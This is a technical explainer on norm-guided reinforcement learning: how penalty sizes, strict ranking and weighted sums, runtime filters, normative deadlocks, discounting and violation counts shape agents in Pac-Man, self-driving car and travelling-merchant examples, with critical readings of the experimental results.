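The proof takes two penalties, p and q, and sets c = p/q. Both are negative, so c is positive. The two non-compliance functions punish exactly the same actions in the same states, and therefore R_N,p(s, a) = c · R_N,q(s, a) at every step. The value of a policy is the expected value of a discounted sum of these rewards, so the factor c can be moved outside the sum:

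V_N,p^π(s) = c · V_N,q^π(s), for every policy π and every state s

Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so a policy with the highest value under p also has the highest value under q. If the car's penalty is −50 instead of −1, the short route has a compliance value of −45 and the long route still has 0.

Since p does not affect the task values, the optimal maximally compliant policies also stay the same. Under strict ranking, if the table starts at zero and the random choices are the same, training also proceeds identically, because every compliance entry is c times as large and the agent ranks its actions as before. The theorem requires a single penalty for all violations. If some violations carry larger penalties than others, the ratios between them can change which policy is best.

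Neufeld concludes that p is irrelevant, fixes it at −1 and regards the problem of choosing a size as solved. For strict ranking this is justified. In a weighted sum, however, the weight multiplies the penalty:

V_x^π(s) + w · V_N,p^π(s) = V_x^π(s) + w · |p| · V_N,−1^π(s)

The weight w and the penalty p affect the agent's choice only through the product w · |p|, which has to exceed 1.9 for the car. A penalty of −1 needs a weight above 1.9, and a penalty of −0.01 needs a weight above 190. The theorem guarantees that the best policy by compliance alone is the same in both cases, but whether an agent that maximizes the weighted sum learns that policy still depends on the weight the designer chooses. The designer also has to retune the weight whenever the task reward changes, as with a penalty added directly to that reward. Convex hull value iteration can find a suitable weight, but only in small,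 fully known environments.

### The car that stays in the garage

Strict ranking avoids this choice, but it can make an agent abandon its task if the task always carries some risk of a violation. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler imagine a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can drive its user to the destination, or it can ignore the user and stay in the garage. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so under a strict ranking the car stays parked. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, similarly notes that a vehicle that never moves will not break a norm by hitting others, but will not reach its destination either. This also happened in an experiment, where Neufeld's Pac-Man stood still in a larger maze under a strict ranking.

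Suppose a trip earns 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a violation with a penalty of −1. Ignoring discounting, the trip has a compliance value of −0.000001, and staying in the garage has a compliance value of 0. Under strict ranking, the car would stay parked because 0 is higher, even if the trip earned a billion points.

A different algorithm would not help, because staying parked is the optimal policy among the maximally compliant ones. A weighted sum also keeps the car in the garage if its weight is large enough to satisfy Neufeld's proposition. With weight w, the trip is worth 10 − 0.000001w, so the car drives only if w is below 10 million. A designer who chooses a weight that low gives up maximal compliance and must decide how much task reward justifies a given risk. Strict ranking removes that decision, because under it no amount of task reward justifies the risk.

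A designer could instead change the norms. If the car had a duty to carry out its user's instructions, staying in the garage would bring a guaranteed penalty of 1, so the car would drive. But the designer would then need a separate norm for every part of the task that the agent must not neglect, and these norms could conflict with the others. Neufeld and colleagues argue that real norms need some margin for error, and they weaken the ranking itself.

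### Rewards that the agent can never collect

Strict ranking can also fail in an environment without risk, depending on how the agent learns the task values it uses to break ties. The Q-learning correction uses the value of the best next action, and with two objectives the designer has to define "best". Neufeld gives the correction with a maximum over all available actions and says the agent has to learn each objective's Q-values individually. Taken literally, this means the task values are calculated as if the agent will break norms whenever doing so earns more task reward, so a compliant agent that relies on them will expect rewards it can never collect.

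Suppose another public road, "lane", leads from the start to a second gate of the private road. At this gate, the car can "enter", which is forbidden and earns 10, or "turn back" to the start, which is legal. The table below compares two ways of learning the task values. One takes the maximum over all next actions, and the other only over those that are maximally compliant.

| Place | Action | Compliance value | Task value, all next actions | Task value, compliant next actions |
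|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | −0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Start | long | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Start | lane | 0 | 9 | 5.90 |
| Second gate | enter | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second gate | turn back | 0 | 8.10 | 6.56 |

At the start, "long" and "lane" tie on compliance. An agent that learned its task values over all next actions breaks the tie in favour of "lane", because 9 is more than 7.29. At the gate it turns back, because entering would be a violation. It then faces the same choice with the same values and takes the lane again. The car never breaks a norm but never arrives, so its actual task value is 0. An agent that uses the values in the last column takes the long route and arrives.

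The weighted sum has the same flaw if it adds two tables that the agent learned separately. At the start, "lane" is worth 9 at every weight, more than either "long" or "short". At the gate, turning back is worth 8.1 and entering is worth 10 − w, so the car enters illegally if w is below 1.9 and drives in circles if w is higher. To avoid this, the agent has to update both tables using the same next action, the one with the highest weighted sum. This amounts to ordinary Q-learning on the single reward R_x + w · R_N.

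Neufeld's proposition about strict ranking is correct if "task value" means the value of continuing compliantly. The proof sketch does not specify this. Other researchers have made the requirement explicit. Tercan and Prabhu warn that an agent that learns each objective's values independently will choose actions that are suboptimal for some of them. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of each lower-ranked objective as the best that can be achieved by policies that already satisfy the higher-ranked ones. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build the restriction into the learning rule. With compliance ranked first, the correction for the task becomes

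Q_x(s, a) ← Q_x(s, a) + α · [ R_x(s, a) + γ · max Q_x(s′, a′) − Q_x(s, a) ], with a′ in eth(s′)

The only change is that the maximum now runs over just the most compliant actions in the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy, which for NGRL is one that performs best on the task among the maximally compliant policies.

The restriction works under a strict ranking because a policy is maximally compliant exactly when it picks one of the most compliant actions in every state. Removing all the other actions leaves an ordinary MDP whose only reward is the task reward, and Q-learning can solve it. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the equation behind Q-learning does not hold in general when objectives have thresholds, because the agent may then accept less than the best on a higher-ranked objective. With compliance at a threshold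 of 0, the agent never accepts less than the best compliance.

Exact ties are rare when the agent learns from chance outcomes. Two equally risky roads will have slightly different entries, so the agent would choose between them based on noise and never compare their task values. Skalse and colleagues therefore let the agent treat all actions within a small tolerance τ (tau) of the best as tied. A tolerance could also let the car leave the garage, because if τ is 0.00001, a trip with a one-in-a-million risk counts as equal to staying parked.

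With a fixed tolerance, however, the size of the penalty matters again. If the designer raises the penalty from −1 to −100, the same trip has a compliance value of −0.0001. The difference now exceeds the tolerance, and the car stays parked again. The agent can also use the tolerance at every step, and the losses can add up to τ/(1 − γ), which is ten times the tolerance when γ is 0.9. Tercan and Prabhu note that the method of Skalse and colleagues requires very small tolerances, which in effect keeps the ranking strict.

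Convergence in the limit also does not show how long training will take or how many norms the agent will break along the way. Regret measures the agent's total shortfall during training compared with the best possible strategy. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, present what they describe as the first multi-objective algorithm with proven regret bounds. Their analysis covers ranked objectives in environments whose transitions and rewards have a linear form.

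Tercan and Prabhu instead have the agent adjust the parameters of its policy directly, in small steps, without using Q-values. Once the first objective has reached its threshold, the agent turns to the second and changes the direction of each step so that it does not undo progress on the first. In one experiment, which resembles NGRL, an agent in a maze has to give avoiding bad tiles priority over saving time. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of its test episodes. This is a reasonable result for a problem on which thresholded Q-learning is known to fail, but the method is far from guaranteed to work, since three runs fell short even on a small maze.

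Schiehl ran the most direct test of the restricted correction for norms, combining it with penalties from the normative supervisor and comparing the resulting agents with Neufeld's in the small Pac-Man maze. After 9,000 training games, Schiehl's table-based agent ate 118 ghosts in 1,000 test games, against 142 for Neufeld's. Chance alone could explain this gap between two single agents, since five copies of Schiehl's agent trained for 19,000 games ate between 8 and 80 ghosts each. Their lower average of 37.4 does suggest that longer training removes many of the remaining violations.

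After 9,000 games, a version of Schiehl's agent with a neural network ate no ghosts and won 98.7% of its tests. Many of those wins are probably due to the network, since in Schiehl's experiments an agent with a network also won far more games than one with a table when neither had norms to follow. Pac-Man is also a mild test of the restriction, because a compliant Pac-Man gives up only the 200 points for eating a scared ghost and can win without them. The restriction would matter more in a task like the car's, where the forbidden action earns the same reward as the lawful route, but sooner.

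## Planning around states where every action breaks a norm

A car at the end of the one-way street breaks a norm whatever it does next. Neufeld calls such a state a normative deadlock. In the notation of the 2024 paper, a state s is a deadlock if

viol(s, a) is not empty for every action a available in s

Waiting counts as an action if the agent can wait, so a car that could lawfully park at the end of the street would not be in a deadlock, even though it would never reach its destination. Whether a state is a deadlock also depends on the norms. If the traffic code allowed cars to reverse out of the street, the end of the street would not be a deadlock.

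Deadlocks also occur in vegan Pac-Man. Pac-Man can always stay where he is, but a scared ghost in the next cell might walk into him, so the supervisor's cautious rules can forbid staying as well as moving. Neufeld and colleagues argue that with two ghosts in the maze, deadlocks occur only when Pac-Man is in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost near each of the two exits, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at its mouth. Two ghosts cannot block every exit of a junction with three or more. In practice, almost every deadlock was of the first kind, and the dead end came up once in 2,000 games.

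An agent in a deadlock can choose only which norm to break, so it can avoid the violation only by acting differently earlier. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Governatori and Rotolo (2008) that agents can sometimes comply only by changing their plans to prevent a situation from arising. NGRL is meant to train agents to do this, whereas its predecessor, the runtime filter, has no way to make them change their plans.

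### The runtime filter

The runtime filter places the normative supervisor between a trained agent and its actions. At every step, it does the following:

1. The theorem prover works out which of the available actions are forbidden or obligatory in the current state.
2. An algorithm called ParseCompliant removes the forbidden actions. If one action is obligatory, it keeps only that one.
3. If no action is left, a second algorithm, LesserEvil, returns the least bad ones.
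4. The agent takes whichever of the remaining actions has the highest task value.

LesserEvil scores each action by temporarily adding to the theory the fact that the action is obligatory. This fact defeats the rules that forbid the action. The prover's log lists which rules applied and which were defeated, and the score is the number of applied rules minus the number of defeated ones. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas. His principle of economy is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

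Suppose one rule forbids the car from entering the private road and another forbids it from reversing. If the car enters, the ban on reversing still applies and the ban on entering is overridden, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing also scores 0. The filter passes both actions to the agent, which enters because entering earns more reward. If a second rule forbade reversing, entering would score 2 − 1 = 1 and reversing 1 − 2 = −1, so the filter would pass only entering.

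Scoring takes longer than an ordinary check because the prover must run separately for every action. In the Pac-Man tests, scoring took 45.6 milliseconds on average. The 2024 paper replaces the score with a direct count of violations, so the least bad actions are those with the fewest violations in the set viol(s, a).

### Why the filter cannot foresee a deadlock

The filter checks one state at a time. At the start of the car's trip, no norm forbids "short" or "long", so the filter leaves both actions available. The agent then chooses by its task values, which it learned without norms. These favour "short", so the car drives down the one-way street. The filter first detects a violation at the end of the street, when the car can no longer avoid one.

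Separating the filter from the policy causes problems even without a deadlock. In the easier version of the example, the street is not one-way, so the car can legally reverse. The filter removes "enter", and the car goes back to the start. Neufeld says it must then find another route, which wastes time. An agent that follows a fixed table would do worse. The table's entries for the start have not changed, so the agent would take the short route again and keep going back and forth forever.

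Something similar happened when Neufeld and colleagues tried to keep Pac-Man from ever eating a ghost. They had the filter forbid the cells with power pellets, which he does not need to win, because ghosts become scared and edible only after he eats one. He ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but he won only 13.9% of them, compared with 90.7% under the plain ban on eating ghosts. They give two reasons. Pac-Man could get trapped next to a power pellet that he was not allowed to eat, even to save himself. In other cases, the filter removed his best move and his second-best was to stand still, so he stayed put until something changed or a ghost caught him.

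That experiment was an attempt to supply the missing foresight by hand. Neufeld and colleagues had tried the same thing in 2021 for a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, who may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. They read the supervisor's records of violations, found four risky points in the maze and wrote a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. In tests of 100 games, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to none. In a later test of 1,000 games, a better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the extra norm, so the benefit remains unproven. The approach also depends on somebody finding the risky places. When the designers marked whole regions around the power pellets as dangerous, Pac-Man could not reach the food there and lost every game.

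Using the filter during training would solve only part of the problem. On the ordinary street, where the car could never enter the private road, the task value of "short" would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 5.90, and the car would learn to take the long route. On the one-way street, the filter has to allow an action at the end, where both options are equally bad. The car would enter, collect its 10 points and learn again that "short" is worth 9. Restricting the agent's actions doesn't teach it about deadlocks as long as breaking a norm there carries no penalty.

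The task reward can draw a filtered agent towards deadlocks. For example, a vegan Pac-Man who has to eat a ghost still receives 200 points for it. Neufeld and colleagues tested a rule that allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once he had broken the ban. He broke it 55 times in 1,000 games, while the agent under the plain ban ate 43 ghosts. They suspect the extra rewards caused the increase, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

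A filter can look ahead if it has at least a simplified model of the environment. In shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, a program uses this model to identify in advance the actions that could lead to an unsafe state, then blocks them. NGRL does not need such a model. Shields also start from specifications in temporal logic, which Neufeld considers well suited to simple safety constraints but less suited to legal and ethical norms.

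### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

The argument that NGRL can avoid deadlocks has four premises.

1. In a deadlock every action violates a norm, so every action receives the penalty. With a penalty of −1, no action there can have a compliance value above −1.
2. The Q-learning correction adds the discounted value of the best next action. An action that always leads into a deadlock on the next step therefore ends up with a compliance value of at most 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.
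3. An action that leads to a route without violations has a compliance value of 0.
4. The agent ranks its actions by compliance first, or uses a weighted sum with a large enough weight.

An agent with both kinds of action available therefore takes the safe one. For the car, "short" has a compliance value of −0.9 and "long" has 0. This difference comes entirely from the learned values, since the supervisor has flagged neither action as a violation and the non-compliance function returns 0 for both.

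The second premise uses the best compliance value in a state, so penalties pass back only from violations that the agent could not have avoided by choosing better later. If a state offers even one lawful action that doesn't force a violation later, its best compliance value is 0, and no penalty passes back to the actions that led to it. On the ordinary street, where reversing is legal, "short" therefore keeps a compliance value of 0 even though the car could go on to enter the private road illegally.

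The same feature delays learning. Suppose all compliance entries start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the car goes down the one-way street three times. It enters the private road on the first and third trips and reverses on the second.

| Trip | Entry for "short" | Entry for "enter" | Entry for "reverse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.225 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

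On the second trip, the entry for "short" stays at 0 because the car has not yet tried reversing. Reversing still has an entry of 0, which makes the deadlock look escapable even though the car has already received a penalty for entering. By the third trip the car has tried both entering and reversing, and "short" falls to −0.225. The entry for "long" is still 0, so under a strict ranking the car now takes the long route unless it is exploring, even though "short" has not yet reached its final value of −0.9.

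In longer chains of actions, the penalty also counts against earlier actions, shrinking by a tenth at each step back. If the car first had to pass through a tunnel that led only to the one-way street, entering the tunnel would have a compliance value of −0.81. When a violation is only possible, the penalty is also multiplied by its probability. Suppose Pac-Man enters a corridor and there is a 10% chance that scared ghosts will have closed both ends on the next step. The move then has a compliance value of about 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09, which is worse than for a corridor with no such risk but better than for one that always ends in a trap.

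### What this foresight depends on

To learn to avoid a deadlock, the agent has to reach it often enough during training to try every action in it. A car that has never been down the one-way street still has an entry of 0 for it. Rare deadlocks are the hardest to learn about. If Pac-Man gets stuck in a dead end once in 2,000 games, an agent that trains for 300 games has about a 14% chance of seeing it happen. Reaching a deadlock also means breaking a norm, so the car has to drive onto some private roads, preferably in a simulation, to learn to avoid them.

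The agent's state description must also distinguish risky places from safe ones. If the car recorded only that it was on a street, the end of the one-way street and the points along the long route would share the same entries, so penalties from the one-way street would also lower the value of the long route. A table with one row for every full state avoids this but becomes too large in complicated environments.

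Planning around deadlocks also requires a safe route. If every route from the start ended in a deadlock, all the compliance values would be negative, and the agent could only choose the route with the smallest expected penalty. In Neufeld's merchant game, for example, the map forces the merchant through one dangerous area, where every action breaks the norm against being there.

The same game gives a simple example of foresight. The 2024 norms ban being in a dangerous area, so stepping into one brings no penalty, but the next action does, whatever it is. The merchant trained with NGRL stayed out of a second dangerous area that it could avoid, although going through it would have earned more, so it must have learned to avoid the step that led there. Neufeld notes that the runtime filter had also produced correct behaviour for this merchant in earlier work, so the game does not show that NGRL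 does better.

### When discounting favours more violations

Because later penalties count for less, an agent may accept more violations in order to postpone them, and the effect grows with distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps away cost 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, so the agent prefers them to a single violation now, which costs 1. Two violations at the same step are the cheaper option whenever they are at least seven steps away. Even an endless series can be the cheaper option. If the agent would break a norm at every step from step k onward, the total cost is

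0.9ᵏ + 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.9ᵏ⁺² + … = 10 × 0.9ᵏ

This is below 1 once k reaches 22. Such an agent would break norms forever, starting in 22 steps, to avoid breaking one norm now.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. At 0.99, two violations ten steps away carry a discounted penalty of about 1.81, so the agent chooses the single violation now. The endless series has a smaller discounted penalty than that single violation only if it starts at least 459 steps away. But higher discount factors tend to slow learning because the values depend on events much further ahead.

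Neufeld proves that a maximally compliant policy minimizes the expected discounted number of violations, in which later violations count less. In the paper's demonstration, the agent also reduces the plain number, as a merchant breaks a norm once to avoid more violations later. With longer gaps between the violations, the same method could lead the agent to accept more violations later to avoid one now. A designer who cares about the plain number has to compare the discount factor with the distances at which deadlocks occur in the environment.

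### The small Pac-Man grid

The first experimental evidence for NGRL comes from Neufeld's 2022 paper, which uses a Pac-Man game on a 5 by 3 grid with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man gains 500 points for winning, loses 500 if the ghost eats him and loses 1 for each step. The experiment uses the benevolence norms, which in effect ban eating the ghost.

Neufeld tested the two NGRL agents and the agent trained without norms, each with and without the runtime filter, for 1,000 games per test.

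| Agent | Runtime filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms in training | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| NGRL, strict ranking | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No norms in training | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |
| NGRL, strict ranking | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

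Even with no filter, the NGRL agents won more games than the agent without norms, because the latter took risks to hunt the ghost. It earned about 142 more points per game from ghosts but lost about 135 by winning less often, so its average score was only slightly higher.

The filter alone eliminated violations but made the agent play much worse. The agent had learned to hunt ghosts, so the filter forced it to use its second-best moves, and it won fewer than half its games. With both methods together, Pac-Man won more often than with any other setup and ate one ghost in 1,000 games. Neufeld confirmed that this was the accident in which Pac-Man and a ghost reach the power pellet at the same moment.

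These results support the complaint that a filter forces an agent to improvise. They provide little evidence about deadlocks, because hardly any can have occurred. The filter lets Pac-Man knowingly eat a ghost only when he has no lawful move, and this never happened in 2,000 filtered games, counting the identical NGRL agents once. The NGRL agent could therefore probably have avoided eating the 142 ghosts it ate without the filter. Schiehl's later finding that longer training removes many such violations supports this.

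Neufeld's figures also appear to come from a single training run per method. A thousand test games measure one trained agent's behaviour well, but they don't show how much another agent trained the same way would differ. The gap between 46.6% and 86.3% of games won is too large for luck in the test games to explain, though its exact size could depend on the training run.

### The larger maze

Deadlocks are more common with two ghosts, and Neufeld's second experiment uses a larger maze with a blue and an orange one. A table of all its states would be far too big, so the agent estimates Q-values from a short list of features:

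Q(s, a) ≈ θ₁·f₁(s, a) + θ₂·f₂(s, a) + … + θₙ·fₙ(s, a)

Each feature f measures something about the situation, such as the distance to an object or the number of ghosts within one step. Training adjusts the weights θ (theta), with one set for the task and another for compliance. Neufeld trained the agents for 300 games and tested them over 1,000, with a ban on eating either ghost.

| Agent | Runtime filter | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
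|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms in training | no | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | no | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| No norms in training | yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

In this maze the filter did not reduce the number of wins. The agent trained with NGRL ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games and the filtered agent ate 43. Neufeld concludes that NGRL is more effective, presumably because the agent learns to avoid some situations in which Pac-Man gets caught between two scared ghosts.

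The difference is too small to support that conclusion. One agent ate 34 ghosts and the other ate 43. If each of these 77 ghosts had been equally likely to be eaten by either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

A better test is to compare the two agents that used the filter. The filter removes every violation that Pac-Man can avoid at the moment of acting, so the remaining violations should be deadlocks and occasional accidents at a power pellet. The filtered agent ate 43 ghosts without NGRL and 21 with it. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Training with penalties seems to have helped Pac-Man avoid deadlocks.

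It may have done so without really planning. In the earlier filter experiments, Neufeld and colleagues had also tested an agent whose features did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. That agent learned to keep away from all ghosts without ever receiving a penalty for breaking a norm. With the filter, in a similar maze, it ate 20 ghosts in 1,000 games. The agent trained with NGRL may have learned the same general aversion, since an agent that stays away from ghosts gets trapped by them less often. To show that an agent plans around deadlocks, an experiment would need traps that the agent could not avoid with such a simple habit, as in the car example.

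In the filtered results, the agent without norm training ate 43 ghosts, 41 of them orange, although the norms treat both colours alike. Neufeld does not explain this imbalance.

Neufeld recommends using NGRL and the filter together, and the figures support this. Training reduces the number of deadlocks, and the filter blocks avoidable violations that the trained agent would otherwise commit. However, running the prover takes time, and because the filter removes any non-compliant action when a compliant one exists, it would also stop an agent from breaking a norm now to prevent several violations later.

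### The Pac-Man that stood still

The results for the larger maze do not include an agent with strict ranking, because that agent never left its starting position.

Pac-Man could have played without risking a violation, unlike the car in the garage, which faces some risk on every trip. He can eat a ghost only after eating a power pellet, and he can win without one. The filtered agent that was barred from power pellets ate no ghosts and still won some games. A policy of collecting food and avoiding power pellets therefore has a compliance value of 0. Standing still has the same compliance value but a lower task value, so it was not the optimal maximally compliant policy by Neufeld's definition.

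The problem probably comes from how the agent estimated its values. In a table that starts at zero, every move that never leads to an unavoidable violation keeps a value of exactly 0, so all such moves tie. A sum of weighted features has no separate entry for each state. Penalties received near scared ghosts change weights that also apply where no ghost is scared, so harmless moves can end up with values slightly below 0. Under a strict ranking, even a tiny difference decides the choice, and the agent never compares task values. The weighted sum tolerates small errors of this kind, which may be why Neufeld could use it in the larger maze.

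### A permission that the agent could not learn

Neufeld then gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts, while orange ones remained forbidden. The same permission had worked in the small grid, but it had no effect on the agent in the larger maze.

The supervisor had applied the permission correctly and no longer penalized moves towards blue ghosts. The problem was a feature that counted the ghosts within one step regardless of colour. Since the agent had only one weight for nearby ghosts, a penalty for eating an orange ghost made it avoid blue ones too. Neufeld replaced this feature with separate features for nearby blue and nearby orange ghosts, and retrained the agent.

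| Agent | Runtime filter | Ghost features | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGRL, weighted sum | no | shared | 91.7% | 1,226.41 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| No norms in training | yes | shared | 89.1% | 1,351.20 | 0.831 | 0.0 |
| NGRL, weighted sum | no | separate | 94.4% | 1,423.87 | 0.813 | 0.020 |

With separate features, the agent used its permission to eat blue ghosts and won more games, but it still ate 20 orange ghosts. The filtered agent ate no orange ghosts. It did not need better features because the filter uses labels that distinguish the ghosts by colour. It also faced fewer deadlocks, since a Pac-Man caught between a blue ghost and an orange one could lawfully eat the blue one. When lawful moves are nearly always available, planning ahead helps little, and an agent that relies only on learned values will make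 mistakes that a simple check would have prevented.

The shared feature made Pac-Man too cautious, but in another environment it could make an agent not cautious enough. If the agent met many harmless objects and few forbidden ones, and its features did not distinguish them, the penalties might be too rare to deter it.

Neufeld suggests that with the right features, the agent might also learn to avoid more deadlocks. The designer would have to choose those features by comparing the norms with detailed knowledge of the environment, and recheck them whenever a norm began to depend on a new distinction. Neufeld warns that this could be unworkable in complex cases. Later versions of NGRL use neural networks, which can learn such distinctions from the raw description of a state.

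## When a violation cannot be avoided

An agent that plans well can still end up in a deadlock, through bad luck or because no other route exists. It then has to break a norm, but some of its options may be worse than others. The original NGRL penalty does not distinguish between them, because it is the same for every action that breaks at least one norm. If the actions also lead to the same later penalties, their compliance values are equal, and the agent chooses by task reward, which does not depend on the norms.

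This was not a problem in the car example, where entering the private road and reversing each break one norm, but it is a problem when the norms specify which violation is better, as contrary-to-duty obligations do.

### Duties that a yes-or-no penalty cannot express

Neufeld illustrates the problem with two norms. The agent ought to do a, and if it does not do a, it ought to do b. In the current state it can only do b or c. As logical rules, the norms are

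- r1: ⇒O a
- r2: ¬a ⇒O b

Doing a is impossible, so the agent should do b. The 2022 test for violations fails here for two reasons, which Neufeld points out in the paper that introduced it. First, the theory does not include the action the agent takes, so the prover cannot derive that a is left undone, and r2 never applies. Second, if the action is added as a fact to solve this, the non-concurrence constraints turn the duty to do a into a ban on every other action. Because these constraints are strict rules, they defeat r2, and the prover derives that b and c are both forbidden.

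The 2024 test handles the same norms correctly. It treats non-concurrence as a fact, so doing b means doing neither a nor c.

| Action | Duties in force | Duties unmet | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | a, b | a | 1 | −1 |
| c | a, b | a, b | 2 | −1 |

The prover's output now shows that b is better, but the non-compliance function discards this information because it checks only whether there is any violation.

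The "gentle murder" example has the same structure. If an agent cannot avoid killing, killing gently breaks one duty and killing brutally breaks two, yet both bring a penalty of −1. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains the general problem using two rules, one against having a dog and one requiring a fence if there is a dog anyway. A theory that sorts situations only into ideal and non-ideal puts a dog with a fence in the same class as a dog without one. Contrary-to-duty obligations need at least three levels: no dog, a dog with a fence, and a dog without a fence.

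Redefining compliance does not help. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine two definitions. Under full compliance, an agent must never violate any duty. The duty to murder gently then has no effect, because an agent that never murders never triggers it. Under weak compliance, an agent may violate a duty if it fulfils the contrary-to-duty obligation that follows. This suits laws under which compensation makes up for a breach, but it would also let an agent murder as long as it did so gently.

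A yes-or-no penalty can still handle a contrary-to-duty obligation that applies at a later step, once the agent is no longer violating the first duty. The agent is then penalized again only if it neglects the later duty. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), for example, an agent that ought to reach a checkpoint may slip north towards a playground, and it then ought to return to the start and try again. The researchers forced the agent to move north and verified that this second duty held from there. Designers could test NGRL agents in a similar way by placing them in a deadlock and watching what they do, since a well-trained agent would seldom get there by itself.

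### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues designed the Travelling Merchant game, which gives a concrete version of the abstract example. A merchant travels through a forest divided into cells, with home on one side and the market on the other. The merchant earns a reward each time it extracts or picks up wood or ore, and another for the goods it brings to market. In the 2024 version, every move must bring the merchant closer to the market.

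The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area to leave home, but it can go around the other. Fighting or unloading ends a bandit attack, while trying to escape often fails and the attack continues. Without norms, the most profitable strategy is to fight through both areas.

The pacifist norms ban being in a dangerous area and require a merchant under attack there to negotiate, which it can do by unloading. The merchant should therefore unload in the first area and go around the second. Neufeld and colleagues wrote full and weak compliance as separate constraints in temporal logic, which describes how things may develop over time, but neither produces this behaviour. Full compliance kept the merchant at home because it could not leave without entering a dangerous area. For weak compliance, they dropped the ban on dangerous areas, and the best remaining path led through both areas.

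When Neufeld trained the merchant with plain NGRL, it chose the right route but fought the bandits in the first area. Fighting there breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, but both actions had the same compliance value, so the merchant fought to keep its goods. The runtime filter's rule for choosing the least bad action does distinguish between them. NGRL had therefore improved the agent's planning but lost the filter's ability to separate a worse violation from a lesser one.

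The yes-or-no penalty gives some guidance about escaping, because a failed attempt keeps the merchant in danger for another step, which brings another penalty. The total penalty reflects how many steps involve a violation, but not how many violations occur at each step.

### Counting violations

Neufeld's remedy is to give the agent a second piece of information, the violation count:

VC_N(s, a) = the number of elements in viol(s, a)

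The penalty stays as it was, and the count serves as a tie-breaker. In each state, the agent makes its choice in three steps:

1. It finds the actions with the highest compliance value.
2. Among these, it keeps the ones with the fewest immediate violations.
3. Among those, it picks one with the highest task value, choosing at random if several tie.

The agent can store the count during training or look it up in the precomputed normative filter, so it does not need the theorem prover during operation.

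For the merchant under attack, fighting and unloading tie at the first step. The second step eliminates fighting because it has a count of 2 and unloading has a count of 1, even though the merchant would keep more valuable goods by fighting. In Neufeld's test, the merchant trained this way unloaded in the first area and went around the second area, as the norms required.

Neufeld also proves a result about the agent's long-term behaviour. Let compl(s, a) be 1 if action a breaks no norm in state s, and 0 otherwise. The expected non-compliance count of a policy π is

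ENCC(π) = E[ (1 − compl₀) + γ·(1 − compl₁) + γ²·(1 − compl₂) + … ]

where compl₀ is the value for the first state and action, compl₁ for the second, and so on. The three-step rule minimizes this quantity. With a penalty of −1, the compliance reward at each step is exactly −(1 − compl), so the compliance value of a policy is its expected non-compliance count with the sign reversed. A policy with the highest compliance value therefore has the lowest count. The rule always picks an action with the highest compliance value, and its other two steps only choose among actions that are equally good by this measure.

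The proof assumes that the agent has learned the correct values. The tie-breaker also requires correct values, because it applies only when compliance values are exactly equal. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the merchant has tried unloading three times and fighting twice, and no further penalties follow either action. The learned compliance values are then −0.875 for unloading and −0.75 for fighting, so the merchant fights without comparing the violation counts. More training removes this difference in a small game with fixed outcomes. As with strict ranking, exact ties may never occur in larger environments.

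The Q-learning correction to the task values, which already considers only the most compliant next actions, must now also exclude actions that the violation count would eliminate. Otherwise, the merchant would value a route through an unavoidable attack as if it could fight and keep its goods.

### Breaking one norm to avoid breaking two

To test the rule over a longer period, Neufeld gave the merchant a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant can either enter the second and then reach the market without further danger, or go around the second and have to pass through the other two. The trained merchant entered the second area, and it unloaded whenever a violation triggered the duty to negotiate.

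This choice depends on the distances, because later violations count for less. If the two areas on the detour were far enough away, the merchant would go around the second area and break the norm twice.

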